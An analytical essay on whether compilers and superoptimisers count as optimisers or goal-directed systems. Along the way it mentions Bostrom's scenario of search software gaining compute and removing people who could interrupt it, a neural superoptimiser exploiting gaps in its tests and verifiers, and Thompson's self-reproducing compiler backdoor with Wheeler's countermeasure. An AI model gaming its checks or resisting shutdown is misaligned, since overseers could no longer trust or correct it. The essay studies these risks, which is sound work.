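# Whether compilers and other deterministic optimisers can be goal-directed

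## What does an optimising compiler do, and what is being asked about it?

A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into machine code, the instructions a processor carries out. An optimising compiler also rewrites the program so that it runs faster or takes less space, while keeping its meaning. Programmers have relied on them since the 1950s, and most of the software on a phone or laptop was compiled with one.

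An optimising compiler improves programs according to a fixed measure of efficiency, often better than a person would by hand. In ordinary use it is also deterministic, so the same source code and settings always give the same output. Nobody expects it to resist being switched off. Whether that is surprising depends on what "optimising" means here, which is hard to define without some idea of how the compiler works internally.

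### One function, from source to machine code

A compiler usually has three parts, which Lattner's *LLVM* calls the front end, the optimiser and the back end. (LLVM is an open-source collection of compiler components used by Clang, a compiler for C and C++.) The front end reads the source code and checks it for errors. The optimiser improves the program in a form that is not tied to any particular programming language or processor. The back end then produces instructions for one kind of processor.

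Take a small piece of C:

```c
unsigned add(unsigned a, unsigned b) {
  return a + b;
}

unsigned total(unsigned x) {
  unsigned fee = add(4, 5);
  unsigned spare = x * 7;
  return x + fee;
}
```

The function `total` adds a fee of nine to the number it receives. It does this in more steps than necessary, and it also computes a product, `spare`, that nothing uses.

Parsing comes first. The front end splits the text into symbols, builds a tree that records how they fit together, and translates the tree into an intermediate representation, a plain, assembly-like language internal to the compiler. In LLVM's version each line performs one operation and stores the result under a name that starts with `%`, and `i32` stands for a 32-bit whole number. Slightly tidied, `total` now looks like this:

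```
define i32 @total(i32 %x) {
  %fee = call i32 @add(i32 4, i32 5)
  %spare = mul i32 %x, 7
  %r = add i32 %x, %fee
  ret i32 %r
}
```

The optimiser runs a sequence of passes over this code, each a separate routine that performs one kind of analysis or rewriting. In LLVM 2.8, a release long out of date, Lattner counted 67 passes at Clang's `-O3` setting and none with optimisation switched off. Three kinds of pass are enough for `total`.

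Inlining replaces a call with the body of the function it calls, so the first line becomes `%fee = add i32 4, 5`. That saves the small overhead of a call, but the larger gain is in what it makes possible. While the addition sat inside `add`, its operands were just `a` and `b`. Now they are 4 and 5, and constant folding, which does arithmetic on known values ahead of time, replaces the line with the number 9. Dead-code elimination deletes instructions whose results nothing uses, and the multiplication goes. LLVM's version of that pass then rechecks the instructions that fed the deleted ones, since they may have become useless in turn. What is left is short:

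```
define i32 @total(i32 %x) {
  %r = add i32 %x, 9
  ret i32 %r
}
```

The rules behind such rewriting can be very simple. Lattner prints the code that simplifies integer subtraction. It replaces X − 0 with X, X − X with 0, and 2X − X with X, and it leaves the instruction unchanged if no pattern matches. A loop applies the rules to each instruction in turn. Enough rules of this kind, together with some analysis of loops, can simplify a program surprisingly far. In *You can't fool the optimiser*, Godbolt (2025) wrote four different functions that add two numbers, one of them with a loop, and the compiler reduced all four to the same form.

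Some rewrites leave the code exactly as efficient as before. For example, LLVM's instruction-combining pass moves a constant to the right-hand side of an addition, turning 9 + x into x + 9, so that later passes have fewer patterns to match.

The back end has to turn the remaining operations into real instructions, a step called instruction selection, and there is usually more than one way to do it. On an x86 processor, the family that Intel and AMD make, the program could copy `x` into the register that holds the result and then add 9, which takes two instructions. Or it could use `lea`, an instruction meant for computing memory addresses, which adds a constant and puts the sum in a new register in one go. In the textbook method every machine instruction is a template with a cost attached, and the compiler covers the program with templates so that the total cost is as low as possible. If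 the code has the shape of a tree, it can find the cheapest cover in time proportional to the tree's size. For code of arbitrary shape the problem is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and compilers mostly settle for shortcuts. After the back end has also assigned values to registers and put the instructions in order, a typical result for `total` is:

```
lea eax, [rdi + 9]
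ret
```

### Keep the meaning, lower the cost

The compiler's task is to reduce the program's estimated use of resources (the objective) while preserving the program's meaning (the constraint).

"Meaning" has an exact sense here, which *Context and motivations* sets out for CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. If the compiler turns a source program S into a compiled program C without reporting an error, then C's observable behaviour must be one that S allows. Observable behaviour covers whether the program stops, whether it stops normally or on an error, its calls to input and output functions, and its reads and writes of certain specially marked variables, which may correspond to hardware devices. It does not cover running time or memory use, so the compiler is free to change these when it optimises.

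Writing B(P) for the set of observable behaviours of a program P, the ideal version of the task is:

> choose C to minimise cost(C), subject to B(C) ⊆ B(S)

The subset sign is needed because the C language leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression. Most compilers reduce the cost without minimising it. "Minimise" is more accurate for superoptimisers, which search for the lowest-cost instruction sequence equivalent to a given one.

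A compiler must give up a speed gain if it cannot establish that the change preserves the program's behaviour. For example, X minus X is always zero for whole numbers, but not for floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions, because infinity minus infinity is not zero in that format. The compiler therefore cannot apply the rule there, however much time it would save. Similarly, a compiler can put an object in fast temporary memory only if no reference to it outlives the function that created it. If the program passes a reference to code in another file, the compiler generally has to assume that the reference may outlive the function, so it cannot use the faster memory.

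Real compilers sometimes break the constraint. CompCert's developers quote a testing project by Yang and colleagues that reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs, and in which every compiler tested silently produced wrong code from some valid program. The one later exception was CompCert's development version of early 2011, for which about six CPU-years of testing found no wrong code. These bugs are mistakes in rules that people wrote. The faulty compilers did not give up correctness to get speed, since they have no way of weighing one against the other.

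The objective comes from a cost model, a fixed table or formula that estimates how much time or space a piece of code will take. LLVM's has three basic values: 0 for an instruction that will be folded into a neighbouring one, 1 for a typical addition, and 4 for a division on x86. Passes add and scale these values, and can choose between several kinds of cost: throughput (how many instructions of a type the processor can complete in a given time), latency (how long one takes to deliver its result), code size, and a weighted sum of size and latency. The values are meant to reflect the hardware. If a processor has five units that can add single numbers and two that can add whole rows of numbers, a row addition should cost 2.5 times as much as a single one. On this scale, `total` began with a call, a multiplication and two additions, and ended with one addition at a cost of 1.

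All of this is estimated without running the program, and the estimate can be wrong. Inlining is the standard example. Each inlined copy of a function makes the program longer, and a program that outgrows the processor's instruction cache, a small fast memory for code, may run slower than before. Compiler writers therefore limit how much length the inlining pass can add, and the pass inlines the calls with the largest estimated benefit within that limit. Programmers can improve the estimate by supplying measurements from a trial run, but the compiler still works to lower the estimate, even when it differs from the true running time.

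### Terms from machine learning

An *objective* is the quantity that a system, or the process that built it, increases or decreases. A compiler's objective is the estimated cost, which people specified. The distinction between the system and the process matters for AI, because a finished system need not pursue the quantity that the process increased.

A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A chess program's policy maps positions to moves. One can describe a compiler as having a policy too, a long hand-written one that maps source code to machine code. The *state* is everything about the system and its surroundings at a given moment that affects what can happen next. In chess, it includes where the pieces stand, whose turn it is and who may still castle, but not what the board is made of. A *reward* is a number that scores what has just happened, say 1 for a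 win and 0 for anything else. *Training* automatically adjusts a program's numerical parameters to improve its score, and a *learned policy* is one whose parameters were set by training instead of by a programmer. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error: the system acts, the state changes, the system receives a reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to more total reward more likely.

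In that loop, each action changes the state from which the next one starts. A chess player who gives up a queen has different moves available ten turns later. In ordinary compilation, one job does not change the starting state of the next. Compiling a spreadsheet program, for example, does not change how long an addition takes in a game compiled afterwards.

### What "is a compiler an optimiser?" could mean

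The question runs together at least three others, and people who disagree about the answer may well be answering different ones.

One question is whether a compiler searches for a best answer. Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of “optimizer”*, gives the example of a linear program solver, which finds the values that make a weighted sum as large as possible within given limits. A system that solves a formal optimisation problem in this way is a *search optimiser*. A compiler does not obviously qualify. Constant folding applies a rule without comparing alternatives, whereas instruction selection by least total cost does compare them.

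Another question is whether a compiler steers the world. A *steering optimiser* reliably pushes its environment towards certain outcomes, as people do. Skalse argues that a system can be either kind of optimiser without being the other. If a linear program solver is connected to some environment, there is no reason for its output to push that environment in any particular direction, unless the connection is peculiar. A simple reinforcement learner that looks up its actions in a table runs no optimisation algorithm inside, but it will come to push its environment in a consistent direction.

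The next question is whether a compiler has a goal. Skalse suggests using "goal-directed" for systems that steer, which would make this the same as the previous question. That seems too quick, because a thermostat steers a room's temperature, yet people still disagree about whether it has a goal or merely a switch. A common working test is whether assuming that a system pursues a particular outcome predicts its behaviour well. The compiler is an awkward case under this test, because assuming that it pursues more efficient code predicts a good deal of what it does.

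None of these addresses what the objective leaves out. The penalty LLVM assigns to an addition depends on the instruction and the processor, not on whether somebody is about to shut the machine down or what happened to the last program the compiler produced. A delivery robot, by contrast, might have a score that drops whenever its battery is empty. Its route determines how much charge is left, so staying charged is worth something under that score, although charging delivers no parcels. We can call this a *state-dependent penalty*, meaning one that depends on the state of the system or its world, where the system's own earlier outputs can change that state. The compiler appears to have no such penalty, though this is less clear within a single compilation, where an early pass changes the code that later passes evaluate.

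These distinctions matter in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, because of an old worry about powerful problem-solving software. Skalse quotes a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which software that is only searching for a solution finds a plan that starts with acquiring more computing power and getting rid of people who might interrupt it. Skalse objects that the passage doesn't explain how searching becomes steering. He compares a computer that solves very large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The difference between them isn't power, since the harmless one might even be the better solver.

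Skalse's point about solvers also applies to compilers, which have been in everyday use for decades. They optimise capably and seem to want nothing. One can take this as reassurance that a system can be good at optimising without wanting to survive. One can also take it as a contrast with agents trained by reinforcement learning. People wrote the compiler's rules and fixed its cost table, and its outputs do not change what it faces next, but such an agent may differ in all three respects. On either reading, we need to know which feature keeps the compiler harmless, and we cannot learn this from its good record alone, because it has all of these features at once.

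## Does a compiler search for the best program?

Parts of some compilers search for the best program, but most of what an ordinary compiler does involves no search. Which parts count depends on the definition. An influential one, from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies and so on) for ones that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents.

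This definition is about how a system works inside, not what it achieves. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but isn't an optimiser, because it runs no algorithm. The person who designed it did the optimising, by looking through possible stoppers for one that worked. The definition also requires a search only for high-scoring options, so a compiler that stops at a fairly good program could still qualify.

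### Rules that compare nothing

Most compiler passes, like the bottle cap, don't search through alternatives. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (Lopes and Regehr, 2018) quotes a rule from the Go compiler that replaces `x ^ (x ^ y)` with `y`, where `^` is bitwise XOR, which undoes itself when applied twice with the same value. The compiler never considers another replacement, and it doesn't check that `y` takes less computation, because whoever wrote the rule already knew that.

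Usually this works just as well as checking. Lopes and Regehr give a case where it doesn't, which I have shortened slightly here into a function that stores two negated numbers and returns their sum:

```c
unsigned bar(unsigned a, unsigned b) {
  x = -a;
  y = -b;
  return (-a) + (-b);
}
```

There are at least three ways to do the arithmetic. If every operation costs 1, they compare as follows:

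| Version | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| As written | −a, −b, (−a) + (−b) | 3 |
| Negate the sum | −a, −b, a + b, −(a + b) | 4 |
| Subtract | −a, −b, (−a) − b | 3 |

In 2018 LLVM had a rule that turned (−a) + (−b) into −(a + b). On its own this is an improvement, because it saves a negation. But the function `bar` has to store −a and −b anyway, so both negations stay and the rule lengthens the code from three operations to four. The rule's author expected that other rules would usually remove the negations. In another function that Lopes and Regehr tried, they did, and five operations became four.

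A search would add up the cost of each of the three versions and keep one of those that cost 3. It couldn't find a lower cost, because the function has to produce three different new values and each operation produces one.

Lopes and Regehr suggest fixing the problem by trying all the rewrites provisionally, tracking which instructions become unnecessary, and committing only to the combinations that improve the program overall. They point to equality saturation for coordination between passes, which keeps the rewritten versions alongside the original instead of overwriting it, and picks the one that scores best at the end. The compiler could keep exactly the rules it has now, and adding the comparison would make it an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

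### Where compilers do compare alternatives

Instruction selection can be a true search. Each instruction has a score, and the textbook method for tree-shaped code uses dynamic programming to find the translation with the lowest total. It starts with the smallest pieces of the tree and records the best translation of each, along with its score. For a larger piece, it tries each instruction that could go at the top and adds that instruction's score to the recorded scores of the pieces left underneath. When it reaches the root, it has found the best translation of the whole tree without listing every possible one. The method chooses between candidates using a table of scores, so it fits the definition.

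Register allocation can work in a similar way. A processor has only a few registers, and values that don't fit have to go to memory, which is slower. One can write this as an integer program, a problem in which every unknown is a whole number. Each pairing of a value with a register has an unknown, which is 1 if the value goes in that register and 0 otherwise. The constraints stop two values from occupying the same register at once, and the objective is the total time spent accessing memory. A general-purpose solver then looks for the assignment that minimises this time. Production compilers mostly use faster approximate methods to keep compile times short.

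An autotuner searches from outside the compiler. It compiles a program with one combination of settings, runs it, times it, then tries another, and keeps the fastest. Twenty on/off settings already give about a million combinations, so it normally has to test only a sample of them. Unlike the compiler's own passes, it scores candidates by their measured running time on the machine.

### Superoptimisers

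A superoptimiser's only task is to search for the best program. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) described the first program of that name. It takes a short piece of machine code and tries every single instruction from a chosen set, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one matches the original's behaviour. Since it tries shorter sequences first, the first match is the shortest.

The example in the paper is `signum`, a function that returns −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. The ordinary compiler produced nine instructions. Massalin estimated that most programmers would need eight and clever ones six. The search found four, for the Motorola 68020 processor. They use the carry flag, a single bit that records whether the last addition or subtraction overflowed:

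| Instruction | Effect | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add d0, d0` | doubles x, moving its sign bit into the carry | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 0 |
| `subx d1, d1` | sets d1 to minus the carry | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 0 |
| `negx d0` | sets the carry to 1 unless x was zero | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| `addx d1, d1` | doubles d1 and adds the carry | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

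There are no comparisons or jumps in it, although the definition of the function consists of little else.

The search is difficult because the number of candidates multiplies with each extra instruction. Massalin's first version used logic to check whether each candidate was equivalent to the original program. It checked about 40 candidates a second and couldn't get past three instructions in reasonable time. The later version instead ran each candidate on chosen inputs. For `signum`, these were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every number from −1024 to 1024. Most wrong programs fail on the first or second input, so this version could test 50,000 candidates a second and reached sequences of 12 instructions in several hours.

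Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up on trying everything. Their program, STOKE, wanders at random through sequences of instructions for x86 processors, guided by a cost:

> cost(R) = eq(R) + perf(R)

Here R is the candidate. The first term, eq, measures how wrong it is. STOKE runs the candidate on test inputs, 32 by default, counts the bits in which its outputs differ from the original's, and adds penalties for crashes and similar errors. The second term, perf, uses the average latencies of the candidate's instructions to estimate how slow it is.

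At each step, STOKE makes a random change, such as replacing an instruction, altering what an instruction operates on, or swapping two instructions. It keeps the change if the cost falls. If the cost rises by Δ, it still keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔ), where β is 0.1 in the STOKE experiments. A change that raises the cost by 10 is therefore kept about 37% of the time. Accepting some bad changes lets the search move on from a program that every small change would make worse.

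STOKE rarely matched expert code when it started from a compiler's output. The best programs often used a different method, which STOKE could not reach through a series of small improvements. Schkufza and colleagues therefore added a first phase that starts from random instructions and looks for correct programs, regardless of speed. A second phase then speeds up both those programs and the compiler's output. Each phase ran for 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines.

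STOKE's best-known result is for a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Its version was 1.6 times as fast as the output of GCC, a standard C compiler, at its `-O3` setting, and slightly faster than assembly code handwritten by experts. STOKE had found a single instruction for a large multiplication that GCC had built out of four smaller ones. But on a loop that walks through a linked list, STOKE's code was slower than GCC's. STOKE could only work on the loop-free code inside the loop, so it missed the saving that mattered, which was to keep a value in a register from one iteration to the next.

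### Candidates that pass the tests and are still wrong

Tests can't establish that two programs are equivalent. Suppose a function returns 1 if its 32-bit input is 123,456,789, and 0 otherwise. A program that always returns 0 is shorter and faster, and testing it on 32 random inputs has only about a one in 134 million chance of exposing the error. Searching for the shortest or fastest program makes this worse, because programs that skip some of the work are often shorter or faster, so the search will tend to select them from the candidates that pass.

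Massalin checked the short results by hand and had yet to find a wrong one. STOKE passes promising candidates to a theorem prover, which looks for any starting state from which the candidate and the original program give different results. If it finds one, that state becomes a new test. Schkufza and colleagues say the number of failed proofs needed to get a reliable set of tests is "quite low", but give no figure. They don't run the prover on every candidate because it managed fewer than 100 checks a second, compared with nearly 500,000 test runs.

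Unlike an ordinary compiler, STOKE adds scores for correctness and speed together during its search, so it may pass through a wrong program on the way to a fast one. It strictly requires correctness only at the final check.

The final check can also be flawed. *Learning to Superoptimize Real-world Programs* (2021) trained a neural network to do the rewriting, and found cases where training had exploited gaps in the tests or mistakes in the verifiers' model of x86 instructions. In response, it combined tests with two separate verifiers and checked by hand the results reported on its test sets. Souper, a superoptimiser for LLVM's intermediate code, had a different problem. *Souper* (2017) reports that several standard benchmark programs misbehaved after Souper optimised them, unless it was prevented from exploiting undefined behaviour, meaning operations to which the language assigns no meaning.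 Some of those benchmarks were already known to contain such operations, so a sound proof of equivalence could still fail to preserve what the programmer intended.

A mistake in a handwritten rule can make the code slower as easily as faster. But a superoptimiser's search will tend to find a mistake in its correctness check if that mistake lets a fast but incorrect program pass. I think this is the most important difference between the two kinds of compiler for what comes later.

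### Why no compiler always finds the smallest program

No compiler can always produce the smallest program equivalent to the one it receives, because such a compiler could be used to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every case.

No compiler can always return the smallest program equivalent to its input. Given any program that needs no input, we can remove its output so that the only observable thing about it is whether it stops. If the program runs forever, the smallest equivalent is a single instruction that jumps back to itself. If it stops, the compiler has to return a program that also stops. We could then tell whether the original program halts by checking whether the result is that single instruction, but Turing showed that no program can always determine this.

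Superoptimisers avoid this by leaving out loops. A sequence without loops always finishes, and with registers of fixed size it has only finitely many possible inputs, so one can in principle decide whether two such sequences are equivalent. But this limits them to small programs. *SuperCoder* (2025) describes existing work on superoptimisation as focused on very short programs without loops. A compiler can still count as an optimiser, since the definition doesn't require it to find the best program.

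### Does it matter where the objective is written?

A compiler can also store the results of a search as fixed rules. In *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, Granlund and Kenner (1992) used a superoptimiser to search for the shortest ways to compute 16 comparisons on IBM's RS/6000 processor. It found sequences of at most three instructions for all 16. Conversations with some of the processor's architects had led Granlund and Kenner to believe that many of these sequences didn't exist. They then added the sequences to GCC as fixed patterns. *EPSO* (2025) describes a more recent tool that searches for better versions of small programs that run inside the operating system, and stores its findings as rewrite rules.

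When GCC uses one of those patterns, its output is as good as the search could make it, but GCC does no searching itself. A compiler that repeated the search every time would produce the same code much more slowly. Hubinger and colleagues' definition counts that slower compiler as an optimiser but not GCC, even though their output is identical.

Stored patterns and a new search can give different results when instruction timings change. Granlund and Kenner wanted to avoid conditional jumps because a jump could take up to three cycles on the RS/6000. If jumps took no time on a later processor, a compiler using the stored patterns would still avoid them until someone edited it. A search with updated timings would give a different answer straight away. Schkufza and colleagues found a real example in a well-known programming trick for cycling through three values, which was designed for processors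 that lack a certain kind of conditional instruction. GCC translated the trick literally for a processor that has the instruction, while STOKE found the simpler version that uses it.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gives a related reason for looking at mechanisms. Two trained systems can behave identically in training but very differently in new situations if one is searching for something and the other is following rules of thumb. He was talking about mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that run a search of their own, but the point applies to compilers too.

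The requirement that the objective be "explicitly represented" is hard to apply to Massalin's program, which never calculates a score for length. It tries short sequences before long ones and stops at the first match, so the preference for short programs exists only in the order of the search. I would still call it an optimiser, since changing the order would change which program it selects, but this requires a generous reading of "explicitly".

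A program can also search without an objective. A supercompiler simplifies a program by running it with unknown inputs and splitting into cases whenever the next step depends on an unknown value. *Solving SAT via Positive Supercompilation* (Hirrolot, 2024) uses one to decide whether a logical formula can be made true, a standard example of a hard search problem. The formula is turned into a tree of if-statements, and the supercompiler removes the branches that can never happen. If a branch ending in "true" remains, the formula can be satisfied. This amounts to working through the possible assignments, but the program never ranks one above another.

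The link between search and goals is also unsettled. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

### Can a short change redirect it?

Under another proposal, a system is an optimiser if it could be changed to score unusually well on any of a wide range of other objectives. Each change must have a much shorter description than a new system built from scratch. This test can be applied without asking where the objective is written. A toaster fails it because its parts are of little help in doing anything except making toast.

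STOKE can easily be redirected to a different goal within program optimisation, so it passes the test there. Schkufza and colleagues point out that a measure of code size, power consumption or disk accesses could replace the speed term without any other change to the search. A rule that replaces X − X with 0 fails the test because it contains no goal that could be changed.

An ordinary compiler falls somewhere between them. Changing one setting can make it optimise programs for size instead of speed, but this works because people wrote rules and cost tables for both purposes beforehand. If we wanted programs that use as little power as possible, changing the cost table would affect only the passes that rely on it, not the fixed rules.

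The phrase "a wide range" is the awkward part of the proposal. A chess program full of handwritten chess knowledge might be very hard to turn into a draughts program, but it would be odd to conclude that it isn't optimising its moves. One can reply that if the program contains a search procedure, that procedure would be useful in building the draughts program, which is all the proposal requires. The same reply applies to a compiler that uses an integer-programming solver to allocate registers. The solver would be just as useful for planning delivery routes, even though the thousands of rewrite rules around it wouldn't help.

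## Does a compiler steer the world towards an outcome?

An ordinary compiler steers almost nothing outside its own memory. It turns source code into machine code and stops, and if somebody then damages the result, the compiler doesn't repair it. It is less clear whether a compiler steers the program it is working on, because parts of the compiler do recover from interference. One famous compiler restored a piece of code that people had removed.

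### Answers that push nothing

Even a very small example shows that a system can be a search optimiser in Skalse's sense without being a steering optimiser. A linear programming solver might look for the largest value of 3x + 2y, where neither number can be negative, x is at most 3, and x + y is at most 4. The answer is x = 3 and y = 1, which gives 11. If x then sets the speed of a robot's left wheel and y the speed of its right wheel, the robot drives in circles, though the problem had nothing to do with circles. A better-designed connection between solver and robot might make the robot drive somewhere useful, but then the direction would come from the connection.

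His opposite case is a reinforcement learner that keeps its actions in a table. If one is trained in a corridor of five squares, with a reward for reaching the fifth, then after enough trial and error the table's entry for each of the first four squares is "go right". The learner then ends up on square 5 wherever it starts, even if someone moves it from square 4 back to square 1 along the way. It now only looks up entries and doesn't compare routes, but it still reliably produces one outcome.

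A commenter on Skalse's post suggests an intermediate case, in which someone describes how the world works in an enormous logical formula and asks a solver for a set of actions that would achieve some goal. Finding such a plan looks less like steering if nobody carries it out, and the commenter eventually leaned towards calling the solver a search optimiser.

A compiled program affects the world when people run it, but its source code determines what those effects are. The same compiler can produce a working program from the source code of a thermostat or a virus. If a compiler steers towards anything, it must be towards programs that run faster or take less space than they would have otherwise, since the only thing its outputs have in common is that they tend to do so.

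### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, makes nearly the same distinction. A selection process, such as simulated annealing, builds a candidate, scores it and tries another. It can try any candidate at any time, trying one doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final choice matters. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, has only one attempt. Each turn the missile makes affects which turns are still possible, and it can't go back and fly a different route.

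STOKE, the random superoptimiser, is clearly a selection process. An ordinary compiler is harder to classify. It resembles a control process in that it follows a single path from source code to machine code, and a bad early step can spoil later ones, as happened with the function `bar`. But whereas a missile's sensors continually track its target, a compiler normally gets no feedback on how fast its program runs. Just-in-time compilers, which compile a program while it is running, are an exception. An ordinary compiler may be more like a gunner who aims using a printed range table and fires once.

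Demski tries several ways to draw an exact line between selection and control, and finds a problem with each. One is to say that in a control process, earlier choices change the value of later ones. This excludes a gambler choosing between slot machines with fixed odds, which Demski counts as control because every pull costs money. Another is to say that in a control process, every result matters as it arrives, but this would include natural selection, which Demski thinks is wrong. He comes close to concluding that selection and control are two ways of analysing a system. For example, a chess program is a controller during a match, where each move is final, and a selector while it compares possible moves.

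A system can control an outcome without searching through alternatives. A thermostat controls a room's temperature just by turning the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. Most compiler passes don't compare alternatives either, but that doesn't rule out steering. We need a test based on what the system does, regardless of its method.

### Flint's test

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so despite disturbances. The system includes both the thing that changes and whatever changes it.

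A ball in a valley passes, because it rolls to the bottom wherever you put it. Moving billiard balls fail, because if you nudge one of them, they come to rest in a different pattern and have no tendency to return to the first. A team of builders passes if we count them together with their site, materials and blueprint, because if you knock down a wall overnight, they will rebuild it the next day.

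Flint's main example from computing is a program that finds the square root of 2. It looks for the value of x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible, by repeatedly taking a small step downhill:

> new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

The estimate starts at 1 and gradually rises to 1.41421. If we pause the program halfway and overwrite the estimate with 5, the next two estimates are 4.54 and 4.20, and they keep falling until they reach 1.41421. Few programs behave like this. As Flint points out, overwriting a variable in running code usually has no effect, crashes the program or makes its answer wrong.

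The program, as Flint prints it, does not recover from every number that the variable can hold, although he describes the basin as containing them all. If we overwrite the estimate with −1, it settles at −1.41421. If we overwrite it with 0, the program stops immediately because the slope there is zero. If we overwrite it with 100, the next estimate is about −3,899 and later ones grow without limit.

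We could also overwrite the 2 in the formula with a 3. The program would then find the square root of 3, and nothing in it would restore the 2. So it can correct a bad estimate but not a change to the problem itself.

### Interfering with a compiler

We can run the same test on `total`, the function that adds nine to its input. Suppose the compiler has simplified the function to `x + 9` in its intermediate code but has not yet run its clean-up passes. We pause the compiler and edit the intermediate code.

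| Edit | What the later passes do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Put back the unused multiplication | Delete it | Correct, no slower |
| Write `9 + x` instead of `x + 9` | Swap the terms back | Correct, no slower |
| Change the 9 to an 8 | Leave it alone | Wrong |

The compiler recovers from the first two edits because they don't change what the function computes. Compilers do this routinely. One reduced Godbolt's four ways of adding two numbers to the same form, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from four different starting points. A compiler therefore has something like a basin of attraction for the programs that its rules can simplify.

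After the third edit, the compiler produces an efficient version of the wrong program. Changing the 2 to a 3 in the square-root program causes the same failure, but a compiler is much more vulnerable to it. The square-root program stores its estimate and its problem separately, so damaging one doesn't change the other. A compiler's passes improve the intermediate code and also use it as their only record of what the program should do, without checking it against the source code.

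STOKE keeps the original program separate from the current candidate and compares every candidate with the original. If we replaced the current candidate with nonsense, its outputs would no longer match the original's, its value under STOKE's cost function would jump, and the search would tend to move back towards a correct program. The search is random, so it might take a long time or end up at a different program.

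But searching for the best program doesn't guarantee recovery. If we moved Massalin's superoptimiser ahead in its list of candidates, past the four-instruction answer for `signum`, it would never go back, and the best program it could then find would be longer. So although it is a search optimiser, it fails Flint's test on the variable it uses to search.

Some analyses inside an ordinary compiler also repeat until they settle, so one might expect them to recover like the square-root program. Liveness analysis is a standard example. It works out which values a program may still need at each point, so that the compiler can reuse the registers that hold the others. Take this function, which adds up the numbers from 1 to `n` and ignores `k`:

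```c
unsigned sum(unsigned n, unsigned k) {
  unsigned s = 0;
  while (n > 0) {
    s = s + n;
    n = n - 1;
  }
  return s;
}
```

The program needs a value just before an instruction if the instruction reads it, or if the program needs it afterwards and the instruction doesn't overwrite it:

> needed before = read here ∪ (needed after − overwritten here)

The simplest form of the analysis starts with empty sets and applies this rule to every instruction repeatedly until a full pass through the code changes nothing. The final set at the top of the loop consists of `n` and `s`.

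If we delete `n` from that set halfway through the analysis, the next pass puts it back, because the loop reads `n`. But if we add `k`, which nothing uses, it stays. The analysis marks `k` as needed at the top of the loop because it is marked as needed at the bottom, and vice versa. The compiler then wastes a register on `k`, although the program still gives the right answer. The analysis therefore corrects the dangerous mistake but not the wasteful one, and after it has finished it can't correct either.

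All of this recovery takes place in the computer's memory during one compilation. If somebody deletes the finished program, the compiler doesn't respond, because it has already stopped running. A build tool such as `make` can act as the thermostat, with the compiler as its heater. When `make` next runs, it detects the missing file and calls the compiler again.

### A compiler that restored what people removed

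The view that compilers don't steer the world towards an outcome is hardest to defend for a compiler that Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, built as a demonstration. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) starts from the fact that the C compiler is itself written in C, so each version has to be compiled by an earlier one.

As a result, a compiler can harmlessly retain information that has been removed from its source code. For example, C programmers can write `\v` for the vertical tab, which has the character code 11. To add this feature, someone first has to put the number 11 in the compiler's source code. Once that version is running, they can replace the 11 with `\v`, since the compiler now recognises it. The number is no longer in the source, but every later compiler inherits it from the one before. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning' program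 as I have seen".

Unwanted code can survive in the same way. Thompson changed the compiler so that it inserted a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. He made a second change so that it inserted both changes whenever it compiled a compiler. He could then delete both from the source code. Anybody who read the source would find nothing wrong, but recompiling it would produce another corrupted compiler.

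This comes uncomfortably close to Flint's definition. People remove the hidden code from the source, and it returns in the next compiler.

However, an honest compiler that compiles itself also settles into a fixed form. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a dissertation by David A. Wheeler, describes a common test based on this. Let s be the compiler's source code, and write c(s, b) for the result of compiling s with the compiler b. We start with some other compiler, b, and build three versions in turn:

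> m0 = c(s, b), m1 = c(s, m0), m2 = c(s, m1)

Suppose a starting compiler compiles the source code s of a new compiler to produce m0, m0 compiles s to produce m1, and m1 compiles s to produce m2. The exact contents of m0 depend on the starting compiler. But if everything is correct and deterministic, m0 behaves as s specifies, so m1 and m2 must be identical, and many different starting compilers lead to the same result. A corrupted compiler can also reproduce itself exactly, so comparing m1 with m2 can't show whether the process has settled on a correct compiler or a corrupted one.

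*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) gives a way to find out by starting from a different compiler. We compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. The two compilers generate different instructions, so the first result will usually look different from the suspect, but it should behave the same way. The second result should therefore match the suspect bit for bit, provided the suspect can reproduce itself from that source. Hidden code that isn't in the source would cause a mismatch, unless the second compiler had been corrupted to insert it too.

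*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. The method requires the suspect compiler's source to define a deterministic compiler, since otherwise even an uncorrupted one might not match. A match only means that people can find out what the compiler does by reading its source, not that the compiler is harmless.

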